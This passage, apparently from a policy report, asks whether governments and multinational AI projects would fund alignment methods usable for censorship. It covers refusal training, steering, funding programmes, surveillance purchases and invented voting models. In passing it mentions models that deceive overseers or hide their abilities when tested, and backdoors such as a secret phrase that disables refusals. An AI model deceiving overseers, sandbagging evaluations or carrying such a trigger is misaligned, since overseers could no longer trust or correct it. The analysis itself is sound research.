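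Measures that serve one of these goals can harm another. Reducing a model's false statements limits misinformation, but Jha and colleagues note that people who fear an AI takeover may object, because a more accurate model could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Their argument is conceptual and they don't measure the effect, but it is enough to show that calling a grant "alignment", or even "truthfulness", does not identify the purpose of the work. A funder would have to ask what the researchers plan to change in the model and whose standard they will use.

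### Which methods are easiest to capture?

Who sets a method's target and whether outsiders could see someone change it are better guides to how easily the method could be misused than the name of its field. The table compares the main methods on both points. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Method | Who sets the target | What outsiders could see of a change |
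|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training data | The people who choose the sources and filters | Gaps in knowledge, which are hard to tell from ordinary ignorance |
| Refusal training | The authors of the policy and the example answers | New refusals, which auditors can count |
| Training from written principles | The authors of the principles | The new text, if the company publishes what it really uses |
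| Value learning from preferences | Whoever selects and instructs the judges | Very little, since the rules can stay the same |
| Activation steering | Whoever chooses the contrasting examples and the conditions | Changed answers, but no change in the weights |
| System prompts | The operator | The new wording, if the operator publishes it |
| Safety classifiers and output filters | Whoever writes the lists and labels | Blocked or vanishing answers, but seldom the list |
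| Honesty training and lie detection | The people who supply the examples of honesty, limited by what the model already represents | A conflict between the model's answers and its own judgment of them |
| Implanting beliefs | The authors of the documents | Little, if the claim is plausible |

Several of the signs in the last column depend on a disclosure that may never happen. Ball and Hackemann point out that prompts and filters also let an operator adapt quickly to scrutiny. In the worst case, the operator turns off a political filter during an audit and turns it back on afterward.

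Honesty research is therefore harder to misuse than refusal training or filtering, provided that the model learned the facts before the censor intervened and that someone independent runs the test. In the four-state project, each government could run that test by putting its own questions to both the base model and the finished model. If neither model knew about an event, the governments would have to examine the pre-training data. Value learning is no harder to misuse than refusal training, and a change in its target may be harder to see.

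## What alignment research do governments pay for?

The categories of alignment research overlap, so the name of a grant programme doesn't show whether a censor could use the results. Published calls and awards do show what governments ask researchers to work on, sometimes how much they spend, and who else is paying. The other funders matter because governments and AI companies now put money into the same funds.

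### A fund with sixteen backers

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and announced its first 60 awards. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals, and about one in 13 applications were funded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

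The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen backers, including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic) and several philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which gives no figure for what British taxpayers contributed.

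The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the call for proposals' two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Both goals concern an AI that does something its developers did not intend, whereas refusal training and output filters mostly deal with people asking for things they should not have. On paper, the fund is therefore not mainly paying for the methods that China's regulators rely on. But a program that monitors an AI and blocks its dangerous actions could also block other things if someone changed its list of what to block.

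Three of the funded projects show how hard it is to sort this work by its possible uses:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that a model can separate fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. This is close to honesty research. Someone still has to decide which sources deserve trust, and a ministry could put the People's Daily at the top.
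- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and what happens when designers make it remember or deliberately forget. Forgetting could protect a user's privacy, or it could remove an awkward subject.
- Two researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A developer could use more predictable training to get closer to any target, so this is controllability research in a fairly pure form.

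The institute chose these examples to illustrate the range of its awards, so they can't show what share of the money went to each kind of work.

How long the money will last is also uncertain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 smaller projects it has funded separately to protect critical infrastructure and services such as finance, healthcare and transport from AI-related disruption. At up to £200,000 each, they cost no more than £4 million in total. These projects are probably less useful to a censor than any of the three above, because they aim to protect the systems around a model and don't need to change what it says.

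### A political aim in writing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, has made a more openly political request of the outside organisations in its AI consortium. In March 2025, it revised the research agreement that members sign, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expects of them, according to the EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content, and asked one group to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

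The Trump administration asked researchers to work on ideological bias four months before its executive order on "woke AI" made neutrality a condition of federal purchases.

The agreement is a type of contract under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with its partners but can't pay them. The new wording could influence what members worked on with NIST, but it came with no funding.

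The request also doesn't define an unbiased answer, so very different projects could claim to reduce ideological bias. One researcher could run a test like the one by Liu and colleagues, who changed only the place names in requests for political help. Such a test can expose political refusals in any country's models, which would help people detect ideological enforcement. Another researcher could retrain a model until it stopped giving answers that the administration considers left-wing, which could itself be ideological enforcement.

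In 2026, NIST reorganised the group as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, described this as part of a continuing move away from safety. NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue, with more emphasis on measurement, standards, investment and adoption. One of the new task groups covers "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). That title could cover political slant, racial discrimination or both. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security, so removing the words "AI safety" from the agreement did not end all work on catastrophic misuse.

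### What researchers from rival countries could agree on

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for technical safety research. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, others from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a few from government AI institutes. The priorities show which kinds of research people from rival countries were willing to endorse together, but the participants contributed as individuals, so the priorities don't bind any government or commit any money.

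*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are built. It defines control as monitoring a system and stepping in where needed so that it "behaves as desired". An external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons can count as development or control, depending on whether one considers the filter part of the system.

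The definitions don't establish who decides what behaviour is desired. A specification defines the desired behaviour, and verification checks whether the system meets it. Validation is meant to catch the deeper mistake of building the wrong system, by checking whether the system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". But a student who asks about June 1989 and a company that must satisfy a regulator need opposite things, and the definition doesn't establish whose needs take priority. Song and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are better than others. The definitions' vagueness may have made it easier for people from rival countries to sign.

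The 2025 edition has no glossary entry or main heading for honesty. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, comes closer to covering it. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since it may then hide its abilities or its real aims. They also ask for better ways to prevent and measure sycophancy, in which a model reinforces a user's harmful beliefs. Both are problems for honesty research, although they appear under loss of control and consumer protection.

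Some of the 2026 priorities would interest a censor more. The consensus recommends shared filters for pre-training data to keep weapons knowledge out of models. For open-weight models, it recommends methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. If durable removal also worked on historical events, people could no longer avoid censorship by running open-weight models themselves.

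This doesn't show that the contributors wanted such a tool. Bengio and colleagues link the filters and removal methods to weapons and sexual abuse material, which researchers in every participating country have good reason to worry about. They also made societal resilience a separate area of research, because attempts to prevent misuse often fail. This area includes shared reporting of serious incidents and faster repair of software vulnerabilities, which could reduce harm without further restricting what a model can discuss.

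### When police buy AI after a protest

Calls for research are usually written in general terms. Purchases can reveal more about motive, because researchers can compare them with recent local events. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for facial recognition in China, using 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The purchasing data came from a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. One city's police ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

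They wanted to know whether unrest led the police to buy more. In simplified form, their calculation for each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) was:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other local factors

The prefecture effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as a city that always buys more technology. The quarter effect controls for anything that changed across the whole country at once. β then measures whether a prefecture bought more than usual after more unrest than usual, and by how much.

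The increase in purchases was about 0.20 standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. Judging by the averages in the paper, 18 more incidents in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs.

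A third factor could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A local building boom, for example, might anger evicted residents while filling the government's accounts. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. In their analysis, they replaced actual unrest with the amount that the weather predicted. Thunder has no obvious connection with police budgets except through its effect on protests, so an increase in purchases after weather-driven unrest is better evidence that unrest caused the purchases.

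This method gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38, but the estimate depends on how the software randomly splits the data. The median over 100 splits was lower, at 0.24, though still positive. The weather could have changed purchases by another route, such as damage to the local economy, but controlling for local output and government revenue made little difference. Weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

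It is harder to show that the technology worked. Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours protests increased unrest less in prefectures with more police AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect of this kind. The police result is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Prefectures also didn't receive the technology at random, so some other difference between them could account for part of the result.

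### What the purchases did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues then looked at what happened to the companies. They called a contract politically motivated if a security body issued it in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than the median. In the two years after winning its first such contract, a company produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. (A program sorted the products by intended customer and was right about 72% of the time, so the commercial figure is approximate.)

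Any government contract might help a company grow, so to isolate the effect of police demand, Beraja and colleagues compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a different public body in a prefecture with as much unrest. The companies with police contracts gained four to ten more products than the others, depending on the method. When the comparison adjusted for company size and contract value, and used actual unrest instead of unrest predicted from the weather, the difference was about four products and no longer statistically significant. Companies with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting.

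Beraja and colleagues think government data is an important part of the explanation. A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of face and video data, which it can also use to improve software for shops or offices. The police got better surveillance, and the companies got data and income that helped them develop other products. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

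The evidence in *AI-tocracy* supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. The paper counts new software products, most of which were improvements to existing technology, not scientific advances. It covers only facial-recognition companies, so it cannot show whether the police contracts drew money and talented people away from other kinds of AI. Knowing this would help greatly in judging whether enforcement changes the direction of research.

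The findings may not carry over to chatbots. The police pay a camera company for surveillance, but China's rules make chatbot companies pay for their own censorship in return for permission to operate. This kind of demand could still stimulate research on cheaper and more precise refusals, since every company would save money by using them, but it is less likely to finance unrelated products. The closest equivalent to the police's video would be an archive of deleted posts. A company that received one could use it to train classifiers and might benefit in much the same way, though Beraja and colleagues have no evidence on this.

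### What budgets leave out

Beraja and colleagues had data on thousands of contracts, but they acknowledge that they inferred the political motive from the timing and did not observe it directly. The motive behind a research grant is harder to infer because there is seldom a local event to compare its timing with. The UK fund made its first 60 awards at once after a months-long competition, so no protest or scandal could explain why one project won and another lost.

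Political demand may also show up in what governments buy rather than in their research budgets. In China, local police departments bought facial recognition, and a list of national science grants would not include those purchases. The American order on "woke AI" also works through purchases. A government can keep its research calls politically neutral and still enforce its views through what it buys and regulates.

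Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop many of the methods at their own expense. OpenAI described its contribution to the UK fund as an addition to its internal alignment work. A government that wants models to refuse certain requests can often leave the research to companies and require the result, as China does with its 95% target. A count of public grants would therefore miss much of the relevant work, and a government that spends little on control methods may still be interested in control.

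Rejected and successful proposals together would be better evidence of what funders want than successful ones alone. The UK fund turned down about 700 applications before the shortlist and another 41 after it. If it published their subjects, an outsider could check whether reviewers preferred control research to honesty research of similar quality or just received more proposals about control. The published criteria for the first stage were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None covered possible misuse of the results, so a reviewer with no political motive could give full marks to a project that would suit a censor.

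## Would a politically divided sponsor favour enforcement tools?

No group of politically opposed states has yet run a joint project to build a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would favour enforcement tools. The closest case is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven countries launched in Paris in December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should start work in the second quarter of 2027, so it has no grants to examine yet. Its members want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, and they probably disagree about speech much less than the four imagined states do.

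The United States and China are talking about AI but aren't building it together. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said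 on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, and that Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chips four days earlier.

Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might agree to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. A politically mixed group has agreed on something slightly broader. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that about 20 countries and the EU called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Australia and Canada among the democracies that signed, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the non-democracies.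 The statement is only a call to action, so it doesn't show how such a group would divide a research budget. For now, we can only work out what the members of a divided sponsor would gain or lose from each kind of research.

### Reasons to vote for control research

Governments that sponsor a joint laboratory can agree on a control method without agreeing on its target. The laboratory could train a model to refuse every question about a harmless subject, such as cheese, while still answering questions about a related one, such as milk. Its scientists would report how many cheese questions the model answered and how many milk questions it wrongly refused. Each government could then replace cheese with a subject of its own, such as a massacre or a party leader, without having to mention that subject at a meeting.

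Researchers can also test honesty methods on harmless subjects, but those methods may still change how a model answers political questions. The general honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen models also weakened the models' political censorship. A government with something to hide could therefore be harmed by honesty research that never mentions politics, whereas a refusal method developed on a harmless subject such as cheese has no political effect until somebody changes its target.

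A government may also want its rivals to have good control methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident. For the same reason, a free-speech state might prefer a rival's AI that obeys the rival's government to one that obeys nobody, which would give it a reason to fund control research even if it dislikes censorship. The comparison is imperfect because AI control methods, unlike permissive action links, can also be used to censor people.

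Home use is also attractive because partners would find it hard to detect. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked a question sees the refusal. A member could therefore use a jointly funded method on its own citizens with little risk of embarrassment abroad until someone ran an audit.

A government that spends heavily on public security also has a financial interest in research that might lower the cost of enforcement. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That spending covers public security in general, and Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total.

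Refusals are also easy to count. Suppose a project's managers report to several governments that distrust each other. They can say that a model now refuses 95% of a list of weapons questions, and any government can run the list to check. An honesty score needs a reference list of facts, and on political subjects the governments would argue about what belongs on it. A sponsor that needs to show progress may therefore come to favour refusals, even if nobody wants censorship.

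Finally, a successful honesty method could embarrass the people who pay for it, and not only in the state with the ruling party. Many governments have an official account of a war, a police shooting or a spying programme that a well-informed model might contradict. Particular officials would be embarrassed immediately, while the benefits of honest models would be spread over everyone who uses them.

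### Reasons to vote against it

A control method works for whoever operates the model. In a shared project, the operator could be a rival or, as with Grok, one person who edits the system prompt. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner in joint research could insert a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. A member that fears either risk has a reason to keep control methods weak, or at least to develop them at home.

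This fear matters more if everyone uses a single copy of the project's model, because whoever operates that copy can mislead all of them. If each government runs its own copy, a rival government can mislead mainly its own citizens.

Scientists may also set the agenda instead of ministers. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most have no foreign authors. Academics often cooperate because a colleague abroad has useful expertise, whatever their governments think of each other. If the members contribute a fixed sum and let reviewers choose the projects, political preferences will have less influence.

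But that wouldn't necessarily help honesty research, because many scientists like problems with a clear number to improve. Governments can also influence the result by choosing the reviewers or writing the call for proposals.

### Does a ruler need an honest model?

One argument against enforcement tools is that censorship deprives rulers of accurate information they need. Where people hide their anger, a small protest can suddenly bring down a government that thought it was safe. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, mentions East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples. Some authoritarian governments therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

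The political scientist Eddie Yang extended this argument to machine learning. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his abstract, where he calls the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment avoid dangerous subjects or use coded language, so their posts contain less information about what they think. As a government represses more speech, programs trained on these posts become worse at recognising dissent, and it can rely on them less for repression.

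In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity. According to Farrell, adding more posts of the same kind made almost no difference, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) call for more research on how censored text influences AI built in democracies and how free text improves the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

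Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about foreign data. He argues that people on Weibo use codes and jokes that people on Western platforms don't, and cites simulations in which extra data failed to make up for the political bias. Both findings could be right, since foreign posts could improve a censor's program without making it good. Law also reports that Chinese platforms still use human reviewers for ambiguous cases.

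The dilemma gives a ruler only a weak reason to vote for honesty research, even if the ruler can keep an honest copy of the model for officials only. Honesty research can't recover opinions that people never wrote down. A model trained only on guarded posts could report everything it represents as true and still give no sign that a city is close to revolt.

A ruler who wants better information may have more use for control research. Liu and colleagues summarise theories in which rulers benefit from tolerating some criticism because it exposes corrupt or incompetent officials. A ruler who wanted citizens to keep complaining about a corrupt mayor, but not to organise a march on the mayor's office, would need a more selective filter than Chinese chatbots seem to have.

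In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Lian describes a related problem, "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A regime that labels too many people or messages as risky provokes a backlash, and one that labels too few misses real threats. Lian argues that better engineering will not remove this trade-off, but it can make both errors rarer, which gives a ruler good reason to pay for it.

The dilemma could also make a joint project more attractive to a censor. If repression has spoiled the censor's data at home, a partner with a free press could supply better data. Much of that data is already public, so the project would add most by giving members access to private records, such as the questions people in the freer countries ask their chatbots. The free-speech state could, and on Yang's evidence should, refuse to share those records.

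Someone could also doubt that rulers care enough about accurate data for any of this to affect a vote. A commenter under Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese regime has survived since 1949, apparently by relying on local officials and informants. This suggests that a government can live with the dilemma for a long time, though it doesn't show that better information would be worthless to the regime.

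### Three members with a veto

An invented example shows how the voting rule and the distribution of the model affect the outcome. Three states, Arden, Brava and Corin, pay equally for a joint project, and every grant needs all three votes. Arden has a free press, Brava's ruling party has several official falsehoods to protect, and Corin is somewhere in between. Each state votes for a proposal if it expects the benefit to exceed its share of the cost.

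Suppose first that each state runs its own copy of the model and decides what that copy refuses.

| | Control research | Honesty research |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 3 | 4 |
| Brava | 3 | −1 |
| Corin | 3 | 1 |
| Result | Passes | Brava vetoes it |

All three vote for control research, regardless of how each plans to use it. Honesty research would bring the group a net benefit of 4, and Arden values it more than control research, but it fails because Brava would lose 1.

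This result depends largely on the veto, since honesty research would pass by two votes to one under majority voting. All three would also vote yes if Arden paid Brava 1.5, leaving Arden with 2.5, Brava with 0.5 and Corin with 1. Such a deal may be hard to arrange, because Brava would have to ask for compensation for no longer being able to lie, and so admit that it had been lying.

### One copy for everyone

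Now suppose the three states share a single copy and, after the research is finished, draw lots to decide who steers it. Leaving aside for now any benefit all three would share, such as protection against bombs, the winner gains 3. Each of the other two loses 4, because a foreign government now controls what their citizens read.

Each state has one chance in three of winning, so the expected value of control research to each is

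(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × −4) = 1 − 8/3 ≈ −1.7

All three states now vote against the method because each has become twice as likely to live under a rival's rules as under its own. The method and the gain from controlling it are the same as before.

The same reasoning works for any number of members. Let n be the number of members, g the gain to the one that steers, and l the loss to each of the others. A member expects to gain if

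g/n − l(n − 1)/n > 0

and multiplying both sides by n gives

g > (n − 1) × l

A project will fund control over a shared model only if one member's gain exceeds the combined loss to the other members. If the gain is 3, each other member's loss must be below 1.5 in a project with three members and below 1 in a project with four. Projects with more members are therefore less likely to fund such control.

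The proposal would still fail if the members had unequal chances of steering. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 4, a state votes yes only if its chance is above 4/7, or about 57%. Two states cannot both have a chance that high, so the proposal would lose even a majority vote. A state that expected to dominate the project might want the research very much, but it would have to pay for it alone.

Separate copies also carry some risk, because their effects can cross borders. Brava might publish its censored weights, or text from its model might end up in Arden's training data. If each member's steering harms every other member by an amount e, control research is worth g − (n − 1) × e to each of them. The condition for a yes vote is the same as before, with e in place of l. In the example, the research still passes if e is 1, since 3 − 2 = 1, but it fails if e is 2.

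Protection against bombs changes the result for the shared copy. If blocking weapons recipes is worth 2 to each state, whoever steers, control research is worth 2 − 1.7, or about 0.3, and passes. A yes vote would then suggest that Brava cares about stopping bombs, because with an even chance of steering, the prospect of enforcement is a reason to vote no. With separate copies, nobody could tell whether Brava voted yes to stop bombs or to censor its citizens.

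Political agreement among the members also affects the result. Suppose Arden leaves, and Brava and Corin want the same subjects banned, so neither loses when the other steers. Control research is then worth 1.5 to each, even with a shared copy and no benefit from stopping bombs. In this example, division protects citizens by giving members a reason to hold back that two like-minded censors would not have.

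That matters because the largest AI powers are forming separate blocs. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes the US-led Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, and the China-inspired World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose 29 founding members include Pakistan and Russia. Kazakhstan joined both, but the US State Department has said that a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively supporting a competing vision. Neither bloc is politically uniform, and the article does not describe either as building a joint model. If either built one, its members might disagree less than Arden and Brava do.

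The numbers in the example are invented, so they are not evidence of which outcome is likely. Governments may also care more about the worst case than the average. A state that could not tolerate even a small chance of a rival steering its citizens' chatbot would reject a shared copy even when the average outcome favoured accepting it.

### Research that rivals can share

If Arden, Brava and Corin shared one copy, with a veto and no common benefit, they would fund neither control nor honesty research. They might still agree on work that doesn't help anyone steer anything. Bucknall and colleagues look for such research by asking how far cooperation between rivals could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help one rival catch up with another, reveal secrets, or create opportunities for harm.

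They compare four areas on these points:

| Area | Why rivals could share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a training run used | It can confirm claims without improving the model | Inspectors learn secrets about hardware, or a backdoor lets a member fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Members bend the rules to suit themselves |
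| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Members can pool costs and check each other's results | Someone misuses the computers or tampers with them |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do | Results become comparable across countries | The tests reveal weapons knowledge or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the harder two. They also warn that protocols can become politicised, because writing them involves negotiation as well as research. A government could try to insert its own idea of a harmful answer into a common standard. They cite Chinese efforts to promote favourable telecommunications standards, but consider such misuse the exception.

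The official contacts between Washington and Beijing fit this ranking fairly well. An incident channel and an exchange of best practices are both protocols, even when the exchange is about testing, and neither requires one government to give the other access to a model.

Bucknall and colleagues do not assess refusal training or activation steering, so their ranking doesn't show whether rivals would cooperate on either. The closest topic they cover is testing the systems that monitor and supervise a model, which they place under infrastructure. They think rivals could test such systems together without the risks of testing the models directly. They leave the benefits of each area to later research, and a divided sponsor would weigh those as well.

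The four risks described by Bucknall and colleagues apply unevenly to refusal methods. Preference training is a safety technique that also improves a model's general performance, as they mention, so a state in the lead might not want to share its advances. Sharing the calculation behind a steering vector would reveal little, because it is simple and already public. The example questions used to build these tools are more sensitive, since a good set could give hints to someone who wants to make a pathogen or show rivals which political topics a government fears. A jointly trained model could also contain a secret phrase that switches its refusals off. None of this suggests that rivals would find refusal research easier to share than verification research, even if each of them would like to have the results.

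### Rules that a charter could set

The members could change these incentives before the first vote by writing rules into the project's charter. For example, the charter could reserve part of the budget for honesty research and require members to approve it together with control research. In the example with separate copies, this package is worth 7 to Arden, 2 to Brava and 4 to Corin, so all three would accept it. The charter has to tie the two together from the start because Brava would prefer control research alone, which is worth 3 to it, and could veto honesty research once the control grants were safe.

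The package fails if any member loses more from honesty research than the 3 it gains from control. The calculation also adds the two values as if they were independent, although Brava might use better control methods to undo whatever honesty training achieved. Protecting the honesty budget guarantees only that the money goes to something called honesty research. Brava's delegates could insist on spending it to study models that misreport their own computer code, which is a real problem in honesty research but no threat to the ruling party. They could also propose to score honesty against an official list of facts.

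A publication rule would instead require each member to publish the subjects its version refuses and the instructions it uses to enforce those refusals. Suppose 1 of the 3 points Brava gains from control research comes from blocking weapons recipes and 2 come from silencing its critics. If the embarrassment of publishing the political refusals outweighed those 2 points, Brava would give them up and keep blocking weapons recipes. Control research would still pass, because it would still be worth 1 point to Brava.

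Embarrassment doesn't work on every government. China already publishes a law that forbids AI services to harm the nation's image, but other members can't learn much from such a vague rule about which questions a chatbot will refuse. Very detailed rules would help people who want weapons recipes find the gaps. A member could also publish one set of rules and use another. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on verifying whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset, which could eventually expose a false claim about refusal training. Such verification would not detect a system prompt or an output filter that the operator added later.

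The charter could also assign research on methods and the choice of targets to separate bodies. A scientific council would fund the methods and test them only on dangers that every member recognises, such as nerve agents. A political council would decide what the shared model refuses, with a unanimous vote required for each subject. No state could then steer the model alone, so none need fear the loss of 4. Members would keep the protection against bombs, and control research would pass because it is worth 2 to each of them.

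Vote trading weakens the safeguard of requiring unanimity on each subject. Arden's president, Brava's ruling party and Corin's royal family might each want the chatbot to refuse to mock them. If each government gains 3 from its own protection and loses 1 from each of the other two, the trade gives each a net gain of 1, so the council approves all three protections even though they leave users, who have no vote, worse off.

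The scientific and political councils' work cannot always be kept separate. Whoever picks the contrasting requests for a steering vector makes a technical choice that also decides what the model will refuse. Every member could also use the scientific council's methods at home, where the political council has no authority. To prevent that, the charter would have to forbid members to use the results outside the shared model. Brava would then lose its main reason for joining, and Arden could not reliably check that Brava obeyed.
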